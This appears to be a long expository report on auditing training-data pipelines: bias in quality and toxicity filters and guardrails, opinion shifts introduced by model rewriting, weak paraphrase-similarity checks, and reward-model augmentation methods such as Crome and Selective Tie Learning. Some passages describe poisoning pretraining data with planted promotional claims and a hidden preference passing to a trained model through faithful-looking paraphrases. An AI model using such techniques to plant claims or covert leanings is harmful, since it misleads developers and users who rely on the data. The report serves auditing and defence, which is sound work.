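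An audit can also lead to a repair, as it did with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's model for making pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data. When its researchers prompted a test model trained on the filtered images with "a ceo", it produced almost exclusively pictures of men. A model trained on the unfiltered images also produced more men than women, but by a smaller margin. The researchers counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. They suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filtering classifiers might also be biased.

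To correct the imbalance, the researchers gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had removed most. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of dog and cat pictures, and a filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. Since the researchers could not list every affected category, they trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. If the probability was 80 percent, images of that sort were four times as common in the unfiltered collection as in the filtered one, and the image got a weight of 4. They deliberately kept this classifier crude, because a precise one might have learned to reproduce the filter.

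After reweighting, the frequencies of both words were within about 1 percent of their original values. However, the method can't restore the images of women that the filter removed, since it just gives more weight to those that passed. It also uses the unfiltered collection as its target, so any bias already there remains.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) carried out the audit on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites that had a page where the owners described themselves, and extracted each site's topic and location, as well as the occupations of individual owners. They then ran ten quality and English-language filters on another page from each site. Because the labels came from what people had written about themselves, the researchers could study authorship without guessing it from style.

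For most of the filters, they simulated keeping only the best-scoring 10 percent of pages and, separately, removing only the worst-scoring 10 percent. When only the top 10 percent were kept, a quality classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text kept 32 percent of pages from news and media sites, over three times the average. When only the bottom 10 percent were removed, the GPT-3 filter removed 33 percent of pages by home inspectors. The scoring method also mattered. Two filters built from Wikipedia ranked topics quite differently (a correlation of 0.38). One was a classifier, and the other measured how predictable a text is to a model of Wikipedia's language.

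Rules that didn't refer to subject matter still strongly affected which subjects were kept. A set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent of pages from sites about law. The researchers found that many heavily filtered pages listed products and had probably relied on pictures.

The language filters tended to give low scores to English pages from Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. Part of the difference came from the topics of the sites, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic. Some pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the filters misclassified as foreign text.

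The researchers expected filters to favour the polished writing of organisations over that of individuals, but found the reverse. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, though they had expected one. They tested each filter separately, so the results don't show what a full sequence of filters would do.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data, ranging from hand-picked sources to lists of banned websites. They found that newer reports tend to describe filtering in general terms, if at all, so they tested seven filters they could reproduce. They used Common Crawl text that mentions people with entries in Wikidata, a public database that records details such as gender and country of birth.

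C4's blocklist removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. The other word list and all three toxicity classifiers also removed mentions of the women more often. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise this pattern, but their figures for quality classifiers show a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1 percent of mentions of Western women and 44.6 percent of mentions of Western men. The blocklist therefore lowered the ratio of women's mentions to men's by about 2 percent, while this quality classifier raised it by 21 percent, so an audit of only the word lists and toxicity classifiers would get the direction of the overall effect wrong.

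The toxicity classifiers also differed in what they flagged as toxic. The classifier used for the Pile, a public text collection, flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences flagged by the classifier for Dolma, the public training data of an earlier Olmo model.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

The most detailed recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four training-data filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers once a language model is in use. The filters were C4's blocklist, a list of slurs called Hatebase, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic MD-Judge. The audit drew its sentences from about 100,000 English documents in Common Crawl and identified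 mentions of gender and region.

C4's blocklist, the crudest of the four filters, agreed best with the guardrails. Its κ was about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama-Guard, while the other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a κ of 0.60 with each other, but Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. Llama-Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, which emphasizes privacy and intellectual property. These two made up 69 percent of the problems it reported in sentences that no filter had flagged, and none of the four filters was designed to look for them.

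Four of the seven systems flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones, and women more often than men:

| Percentage of sentences flagged | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Hatebase, by contrast, flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5 percent) than cisgender ones (5.7 percent). The researchers attributed this to its vocabulary, which lacks slurs against transgender people.

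The researchers calculated these rates only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, rather than among all sentences, which can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the blocklist flags 50 from each. The other filters flag a further 15 from the first group and 53 from the second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 77 percent (50 of 65) for the first group and 49 percent (50 of 103) for the second, even though it flags 5 percent of all sentences about each group. The guardrails tend to agree with the blocklist, so their rates could shift in the same way. The four rows of the table are therefore not independent confirmations.

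The evidence is better for women, because Stranisci and Hardmeier used all the sentences in their sample and still found that the blocklist removed mentions of women more often. Neither study gives a comparable rate for transgender mentions. The gap for those mentions may well be real, but its size is unknown.

The regional figures also warrant caution. The blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of Central American mentions, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1 percent and HateBERT 0.4 percent. The researchers included any region with at least 50 sentences. A rate so close to 100 percent may mean that most of the Central American sentences came from one narrow kind of page.

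Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that filters had flagged and 91.3 percent of the text that guardrails had flagged. The students agreed 85 percent of the time, but κ was only 0.46 because both usually chose to keep a sentence, which would have produced about 72 percent agreement by chance. The researchers chose to include extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. Those are probably less clear-cut than sentences that every system flags, so the students would likely have kept less of a random sample of flagged text.

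Other filters have also removed a lot of acceptable material. Most of the documents that C4's blocklist removed were not largely sexual, and OpenAI admitted that most of the images it filtered out for DALL·E 2, about 5 percent of the collection, did not violate its content policy.

The students' reasons are at least as useful as their totals. They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. They wanted to keep another 54 for the political views expressed in them. They disagreed about sexual advertising, marking 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 very similar ones for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. A developer can't settle such cases by making a filter more accurate, since someone first has to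 decide whether the text should be kept.

### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter despite these problems. Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or pornography, and a model learns to produce text like its training data. OpenAI set its image filters to catch nearly all objectionable images, even though they also wrongly flagged many harmless ones. It reasoned that it could teach a model something new later but would struggle to make it forget. This is a reasonable argument for a strict filter, provided that the developer later restores the harmless material.

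Filtering for one purpose can work against another. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of data. Removing toxic text made the models produce less of it but weakened their general performance. Removing low-quality text improved performance on the tasks tested, despite leaving less data. It also made toxic output more common.

In their data, highly toxic documents scored better for quality than documents with little toxicity, and books were both the most toxic source and a high-quality one, which makes the second result less surprising. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found this pattern in individual sentences. Their Reddit-based quality classifier kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer who sets the thresholds for both kinds of filter is therefore deciding how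 much capability to give up to reduce toxicity, and an auditor can ask for the reasons.

The capability argument for filtering may weaken as computing power grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 percent and about half of the tokens. Small models did better on filtered text, but after enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

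Larger samples, of up to 10 billion tokens, showed the same pattern but required more computation. The researchers extrapolated that training on a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. By these estimates, filtering still helps at the scale of the whole web.

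Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well models predicted three collections of fairly clean text. They did not test whether the models insulted anyone or how they behaved after later stages of training. Their result is therefore evidence about filters meant to make a model more capable, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should remove text to keep a model from repeating it. If computing power reaches the level they project, developers will find it harder to defend a quality filter as purely technical and will have to say which text they want to keep out and why.

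## Checking rewritten text and paraphrases for changed opinions

Unlike filtering, which doesn't change the wording of the texts it keeps, rewriting can reverse an opinion without removing any documents, so keep rates won't reveal the change. Rewriting is also common. Wang and Renda (2026) call rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining data in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*.

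### How rewriting pipelines work

Many pipelines build on WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), which Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They took passages from C4 and limited each to 300 tokens, because longer ones often lost information when rewritten. A small open model, Mistral 7B, then rewrote each passage. One prompt asked for a paraphrase in high-quality English "as in sentences on Wikipedia". Others asked for text a toddler could understand, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers. A model trained on equal amounts of original and rewritten text learned about three times as fast as one trained on C4 alone.

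Later developers rewrote text on a larger scale and differed in how much freedom they gave the rewriting model. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reused the Wikipedia prompt to clean up low-quality web pages, and produced over 1.8 trillion tokens of synthetic text in all. *Recycling the Web* (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model draw on its own knowledge and reasoning, and acknowledges that this lets the model change a document's content. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the prompt, the rewriting model and the source text separately, then used the best combination to build a 486-billion-token dataset.

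Some pipelines include a paraphrase filter, which scores how closely a rewrite matches the original in meaning and discards it if the score is below a threshold. Maini and colleagues only spot-checked 1,000 samples, by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. Rewrites were generally more similar to their originals than two unrelated passages were to each other.

A developer's judgment about opinions can affect the rewritten text through the prompt and through the test for "same meaning". The rewriting model can also add leanings that the developer may never have considered.

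### What the prompt does to a claim

Rewriting text in a new style can change its content. A model that imitates Wikipedia's neutral style, for instance, may turn a boast or a complaint into a flat report. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted claims that one company was better than a rival into web documents, then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the documents with WRAP's Wikipedia prompt. The claim was still present in 65.3 percent of 300 documents, according to a language model judge.

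Rewriting is therefore a poor way to remove propaganda from training data. It also doesn't reliably preserve opinions, since about a third of the claims disappeared even though the prompt asked only for a paraphrase. The experiment doesn't show whether sincere opinions disappear at the same rate.

The style can also change what a later filter keeps. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), three quality classifiers gave web pages higher scores after a model rewrote them in Wikipedia style.

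Some developers try to prevent changes by forbidding them. The system prompt reproduced in *KItCAT* (2026) instructs the model to preserve the meaning, the facts and every specific detail, and to add and omit nothing. An auditor can quote this prompt as a clear statement of what the developer wants, but it doesn't show whether the model complies.

### The rewriting model's own leanings

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested how well language models follow instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning" when they improve political text. Nine models improved Twitter posts that people had labelled as for or against one of six topics, with up to 200 posts per side on each topic. To measure stance, the researchers built five classifiers per topic, which compare a post's embedding with the average embeddings of posts for and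 against. The classifiers' combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

Even among rewrites that stayed on their original side, the scores shifted in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved posts towards the favourable side on five topics and towards the unfavourable side on atheism. Other rewrites changed sides altogether. The table gives the percentages for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test:

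| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Some of the flips look like misread sarcasm. One post called it "SO ALARMING" that ice was cracking in summer and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model rewrote the post as an earnest warning tagged #ClimateAction.

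An auditor can work out what such rates would do to a collection of texts. If a share s of the texts is in favour, a is the rate of flips from for to against, and b is the rate in the other direction, the new share in favour is

s · (1 − a) + (1 − s) · b

With equal numbers of posts for and against feminism, Gemma's flip rates would raise the share in favour from 50 to 80 percent, and Luna's would raise it to 59 percent. Mixing the rewrites with an equal amount of original text, as in WRAP, would reduce those figures to about 65 and 54 percent. On Donald Trump, Gemma's flips nearly cancel out, so the mix stays at 50–50 even though about 8 percent of the posts now express the opposite of what their authors thought. An audit should therefore report both flip rates as well as the final mix.

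These calculations use rates measured on edited social media posts, and nobody has shown that those rates hold for training corpora. The posts were short and opinionated, whereas most web pages take no side on these topics. Some prompts asked for a more engaging post, which may lead a model to strengthen opinions in a way that a request for encyclopedic prose would not. Tsirtsis and colleagues also didn't train a model on the rewritten posts, so their study doesn't show how far a changed mix of opinions carries over into a trained model.

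The flip rates themselves are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers used only posts that their classifiers had labelled correctly, so every mistake on a rewritten post counts as a flip. On feminism, the classifiers were right about 82 percent of all the human posts. Random mistakes would probably cause flips in both directions, and rates of 0.4 percent one way and 60.8 percent the other are far too lopsided for that. But a classifier that mistakes a cheerful, polished tone for support could produce a lopsided result, and no person checked the labels on the rewrites. Cases like this need a second kind of evidence, which the researchers got by changing Gemma's instructions. When they added increasingly conservative viewpoints, its shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, which a polished tone alone wouldn't explain.

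A model's rewrites need to be tested directly, because its stated opinions don't reliably predict how it will change the opinions in a text. Across models and topics, the opinions models stated when asked correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction in which they shifted posts. For example, the models tended to write favourable statements about atheism but shifted other people's posts against it.

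Rewriting also changes how an opinion comes across. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had language models improve student essays and short arguments, and compared the versions on 57 measures. The essays became shorter, with longer words and merged sentences, while the very short arguments grew by about 40 percent. Models rated the rewritten versions as more persuasive and coherent. The English texts became more negative in tone and the German ones more positive. This is a change in sentiment, which is different from stance, since an essay against smoking can become more negative without changing sides. Still, a shorter essay may have lost the qualifications that made its opinion moderate, and a label of "for" or "against" wouldn't show the loss.

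A leaning can reach the new model even when the rewritten texts look faithful. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

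The fine-tuned copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar transfer of a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B.

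Gisler and colleagues tested only a harmless preference, and only with a rewriting model and a student that were copies of the same model. Evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. But developers have reason to use a setup close to the same-model case, since Wang and Renda found that a model can benefit when another model of the same size rewrites its pretraining data.

### Why a similarity score can pass the opposite opinion

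Many tests of meaning compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, show that this similarity can be higher for a text that reverses an opinion than for one that restates it. In their example, someone wrote that "it should be legal" and that religion has no place in politics. One altered version keeps nearly all the words but says "illegal" and gives religion a place in politics. Another restates the original opinion in new words, saying that true freedom requires secular legislation. A standard embedding model gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the restatement 0.82.

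A paraphrase filter with a threshold of 0.85 would keep the reversed sentence and drop the one that agrees with the author. A threshold of 0.80 would keep both, and 0.90 would drop both. No threshold keeps only the sentence that agrees with the author, because the reversed one scores higher.

The reason is that the similarity adds up contributions from everything the embedding represents:

similarity = contribution of stance + contribution of topic, wording and style

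Suppose stance contributes +0.05 when two texts agree and −0.05 when they disagree. If the reversed sentence gets 0.92 for its nearly identical wording, its total is 0.87. If the faithful one gets 0.77 for its new wording, its total is 0.82. The embedding reflects the disagreement, but the reversed sentence still scores higher because it shares more words with the original.

Blair and colleagues built 875 sets of this kind from statements by real participants in online deliberations. The best of four embedding models ranked the statement with the same opinion higher in 48 percent of the sets, and the other three did so in 6 to 27 percent. On ordinary statements the same models were right 58 to 65 percent of the time, probably because people who agree also tend to use similar words. The researchers designed the sets to be difficult, so the results are not error rates for a working pipeline,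 but they do show that a high similarity score is weak evidence that a rewrite kept the original opinion. Retraining the embedding model on such cases put the example in the right order, but only narrowly, with similarity scores of 0.81 and 0.79.

The threshold also interacts with whatever else the developer rewards. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained a small rewriting model with a reward that adds up four parts:

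- three points for each point by which the rewrite improves on the original's quality score
- one point if its BERTScore, a measure of similarity that compares texts token by token, is at least 0.65
- one point if it keeps the original's structure
- one point if it is at most 1.25 times as long.

A one-point gain in quality therefore counts as much as passing all three faithfulness tests. A rewrite gets no extra credit for similarity above 0.65. Blair and colleagues did not test BERTScore, but a sentence that gains or loses a "not" still matches its original on almost every other token.

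Yu and Xiong also checked rewrites more directly, by extracting key points from 30,000 documents and testing whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. Their model's rewrites supported 95 percent of the points. This method can catch a reversed opinion that a similarity score misses, if the opinion is among the key points.

A language model that judges fidelity, like the one Gisler and colleagues used, can also catch reversals. They had another model search the accepted paraphrases about dolphins for reversed or softened sentiment, then read the cases it flagged and found seven, or 0.3 percent. But a strict judge can reject paraphrases of some opinions more often than others. Paraphrases of the insulting sentences failed more often, so the researchers generated 50 per sentence instead of 15 or 16. A developer who makes only one rewrite of each text would lose more of the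 hostile texts. The same problem can arise when developers use paraphrases to make reward models more consistent.

### Rewriting as an open correction of content

Some developers want rewriting to change a text's claims. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, announced on X that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain on the result. He did not give a rule for deciding what counts as an error or a way to object to a correction. The announcement is not evidence that xAI carried out either step of the plan.

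A rewriting model can also correct a text without marking the correction. Maini and colleagues trained a model only on rewritten text, and it scored 44 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against about 34 percent for models trained on C4. They suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions. If so, it changed what some texts claimed, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion from the similarity check that rewrites keep the meaning without adding information. They also recommend synthetic data as a way to build fairness and other values into a model.

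To check intended corrections, an auditor needs a list of the changed claims, with the evidence for each change, and a sample of the claims the model left alone. The sample can show whether the model corrected only one side's errors, which would also shift the balance of opinion. A paraphrase filter is the wrong test for these corrections because a successful correction changes the meaning.

The wording of the instruction needs careful checking, because even an instruction about truthfulness can favour one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the published prompt behind X's "Explain this post" feature on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The difference was no longer statistically significant without a guideline that told Grok to be truthful and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.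 Explaining a post is, however, a different task from rewriting a corpus.

### Auditing stance before and after rewriting

The auditor first chooses several contested topics and samples texts on both sides of each from the material that reaches the rewriting model. The auditor also includes some neutral texts, because rewriting can add an opinion to a text that had none. The auditor then runs the texts through the developer's actual pipeline and saves every rewrite, including those the paraphrase filter rejects.

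Next, people label the originals and rewrites, in random order and without being told which is which, as for, against or neither. A classifier can do most of the labelling if the sample is large, but the auditor should check it against human labels on originals and rewrites separately, since it may be less accurate on one of them. The auditor should report both flip rates, the share of opinions that became neutral, and the share of each side's texts that the filter kept.

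The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. The auditor needs about 280 texts on each side of a topic to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 5 and 1 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Telling 5 percent from 2 percent takes nearly 600 on each side. These are counts of different original texts, because rewriting 100 texts six times each shows how much the model's rewrites of the same text vary but doesn't provide 600 independent cases.

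As a control, the auditor should run the same texts through a second rewriting model with the same prompt. Suppose that, out of 400 texts against a policy, the developer's model flips 40 that the second model does not, and the second model flips 15 that the developer's model does not. The developer's model then flips about 6 percentage points more, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, and the auditor can attribute that difference to the choice of model.

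If both models shift opinions equally, the cause may be the prompt or a leaning that the models share. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar shifts across model families, so agreement between two models doesn't rule out either model as a cause. Repeating the test with a plainer prompt, such as one that asks only for corrected spelling and grammar, can help distinguish the two explanations.

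A stance audit can't detect the kind of transfer Gisler and colleagues found, because the opinions in the texts don't change. To detect it, the auditor has to know which model rewrote the texts and under what instructions, and test that model directly for unwanted leanings.

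## Examining the augmentations used to train reward models

Developers also rewrite answers to train a reward model on which differences should affect its scores and which should not. Preference labels don't include reasons, so the model may otherwise learn to reward length or bullet points instead of substance.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct answer that was either about 171 words or padded to about 477. One older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

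Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that collecting more labels from the same source doesn't solve the problem, because the new pairs favour the same unwanted attributes. Developers therefore add pairs that break the link between those attributes and the labels.

### Paraphrases that should score the same

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and answers in RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. They used 28 kinds of changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding quotation marks or typing errors. Accuracy fell across the leading models they tested. In one case, swapping the format of the final answers in mathematics solutions cut accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

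To make reward models steadier, the researchers added a penalty to training. Each answer y to a prompt x has a target score s, and a language model writes a paraphrase ỹ of the answer. Training then minimises the average of

(RM(x,y) − s)² + α · (RM(x,y) − RM(x,ỹ))²

where RM is the reward model's score and α is usually 10. The first term pulls the score towards its target, and the second pulls the scores of the answer and its paraphrase together. Suppose the target is 4, and the model gives the original 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.2. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.36, or 3.6, so training works mostly on closing the gap between the two versions.

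On ordinary chat questions, the alterations lowered a standard reward model's accuracy from 93.6 to 78.3 percent and the penalised model's from 90.5 to 82.6 percent. On safety questions, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one both with and without the alterations, perhaps because the training data contained no safety examples.

This method has no written list of things to ignore, so in effect it specifies that the reward model should ignore whatever the paraphrasing model changes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee that paraphrases keep the meaning. If the paraphrasing model drops the word "probably", the penalty trains the reward model to give the same score with or without it.

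The penalty is also stricter than the benchmark because it penalizes any difference in scores. Wu and colleagues accept that an answer wrapped in quotation marks might deserve a lower score for style, so the benchmark mainly checks whether the better answer still scores higher.

Even the claim that an alteration preserves the ranking can involve a judgment. One alteration adds the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a faulty one. The programs run as before, so the ranking should hold if only their behaviour counts, but a programming teacher who also marks comments might rank the programs differently.

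### Crome and the attributes that should count

Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from what should matter. It divides the properties of an answer into causal attributes, which determine its quality, and spurious attributes, which only tend to accompany quality. The method has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and two answers. It names five attributes for judging answers to that question and gives them importance scores that add up to 1. For each attribute, it lists five elements of an answer that would raise or lower it.
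2. Gemini rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on one attribute, or the rejected answer to make it better on one, with instructions to leave everything else alone. Another prompt asks whether the rewrite succeeded.
3. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the version that is better on the chosen attribute gets the preferred label.
4. The researchers attach pairs of answers to unrelated questions and label them as ties.
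5. They discard new pairs that a reward model trained only on the original data already judges about right.

The original dataset had about 60,000 pairs, and the final one was about 3.5 times as large.

Because of the ties in step 4, the researchers don't have to name any spurious attributes. If someone asks about plumbing and gets an answer about global warming, the answer is equally useless with or without a table. But such a tie only shows that tables don't matter in irrelevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson as rewarding bullet points only if the content is relevant, so a reward model could satisfy every tie and still overvalue bullet points in relevant answers. The ties can also be too broad, because an irrelevant answer that insults the user would tie with one that doesn't.

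The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that also uses ties. In the last row, the smaller Gemma 3 27B, instead of Gemini, wrote the attribute lists and rewrites.

| Training method | RewardBench average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
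| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Crome with Gemini | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |
| Crome with Gemma 3 | 85.2 | 68.8 | 83.5 | 91.1 | 67.9 |

These models compare two answers directly. With models that score each answer separately, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.0 points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

Srivastava and colleagues also had reward models choose the best of 32 answers to each prompt. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45 percent of the time and the ordinary reward model's 22 percent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. However, they instructed GPT-4 to focus on content rather than style, formatting, length or politeness, unless these affected clarity or usefulness. This is good evidence that Crome's reward model follows that standard, but weaker evidence that users with other standards would prefer its choices.

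### Selective Tie Learning and the attributes that should not count

Selective Tie Learning requires someone to name the spurious attribute first. Moya and colleagues take a preferred answer and change only that attribute. They label either the original or the altered version as preferred at random, with equal probability, so that neither is preferred on average. They use these tied pairs in DPO, where the scores are implicit rewards.

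Large numbers of ties make training expensive, so the method selects those likely to have the most effect. If m is the difference in implicit reward between the two versions, the strength of a tie's push on the model is proportional to the size of

tanh(m/2)

This is 0 when the model already treats the versions equally, 0.05 at m = 0.1 and 0.76 at m = 2. The simpler of the paper's two selection rules keeps the ties with the largest differences, whichever version scores higher. Moya and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that no other rule based only on these differences does better on average.

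In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to recommend hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance and star rating, plus a random amount. Seven other details, including lobby size and building age, usually looked better for the better hotel in training and worse for it in the test. When trained without ties, the model picked the better hotel in 30.5 percent of test pairs. Adding 500 randomly chosen ties raised this to 74.6 percent, and adding the 500 ties with the largest differences raised it to 92.1 percent.

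In a second experiment, the safer answer usually contained more copies of an emoji in the training data and fewer in the test data. Using 500 selected ties gave 68.4 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for random ones. Using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1 to 92.6 percent, because the model relied less on the number of emojis, which still helped identify the safer answer there.

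Moya and colleagues wrote the formula for hotel quality, so they knew that their ties were correct. Real travellers might object to some of them, because the seven details that were supposed not to matter included the floor number and the year of the last renovation. Someone who can't climb stairs, for example, has good reason to care about the floor.

Selection can make such mistakes worse because it favours ties where the model's scores conflict most with the label. If some pairs in the pool differ in real quality, a good model will score the two versions far apart, and the rule will tend to pick those pairs. Crome's filter carries a similar risk because it keeps pairs on which the original reward model's scores conflict with the new label. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the selected pairs as well as a sample of the pool. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable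 ties when nobody knows the spurious attribute.

### The attribute list as a specification

Choosing which attributes count specifies what makes an answer good, even when a paper presents the choice as data preparation. In Crome, the researchers wrote the prompt that asks for attributes, and Gemini wrote a separate list for each question. The paper includes the prompts and one worked example, so readers can check the procedure but not most of the lists.

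In the worked example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini's attributes are accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Elsewhere, the paper uses formatting as an example of a spurious attribute. Both choices are reasonable, since this user asked for a table, but they show that an auditor can't infer how the method treats a particular question from a general statement such as "formatting is spurious".

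The importance scores don't determine how much each attribute matters in the trained model either, because the training loss doesn't include them. The balance between attributes depends on how many pairs for each attribute pass the filter and how far apart training pushes the scores within each pair.

The preferred answer ends with a reminder that global warming is complex and has many causes. On the list, such a reminder counts towards both completeness and clarity, but unnecessary concluding phrases count against conciseness. A rewriting model could therefore add the sentence to improve completeness or clarity and delete it to improve conciseness. The rewrites also don't always separate the attributes. To make the answer less clear, Gemini removed the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, but the list also counts that explanation under completeness. The checking step passed this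 rewrite.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that classes concreteness as superficial, along with length and assertiveness, whereas Gemini's list counts specific examples as a merit. The benchmark may target details that only look informative, but a developer working from the word "concreteness" alone could easily create pairs labelled as ties that cancel Crome's pairs.

Whether politeness should count as spurious is also open to dispute. Srivastava and colleagues treat the opening "Sure, I can help you with that" as potentially spurious, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". The developer of a tutor for young children might want both. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that politeness had limited influence on which answers people preferred in its data, so an auditor can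 also ask whether there was much bias to remove.

The table gives some idea of how much it matters which model writes the lists. Replacing Gemini with Gemma 3 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on safety and 4.8 points on reWordBench. This doesn't isolate the effect of the lists, because Gemma 3 also wrote the rewrites.

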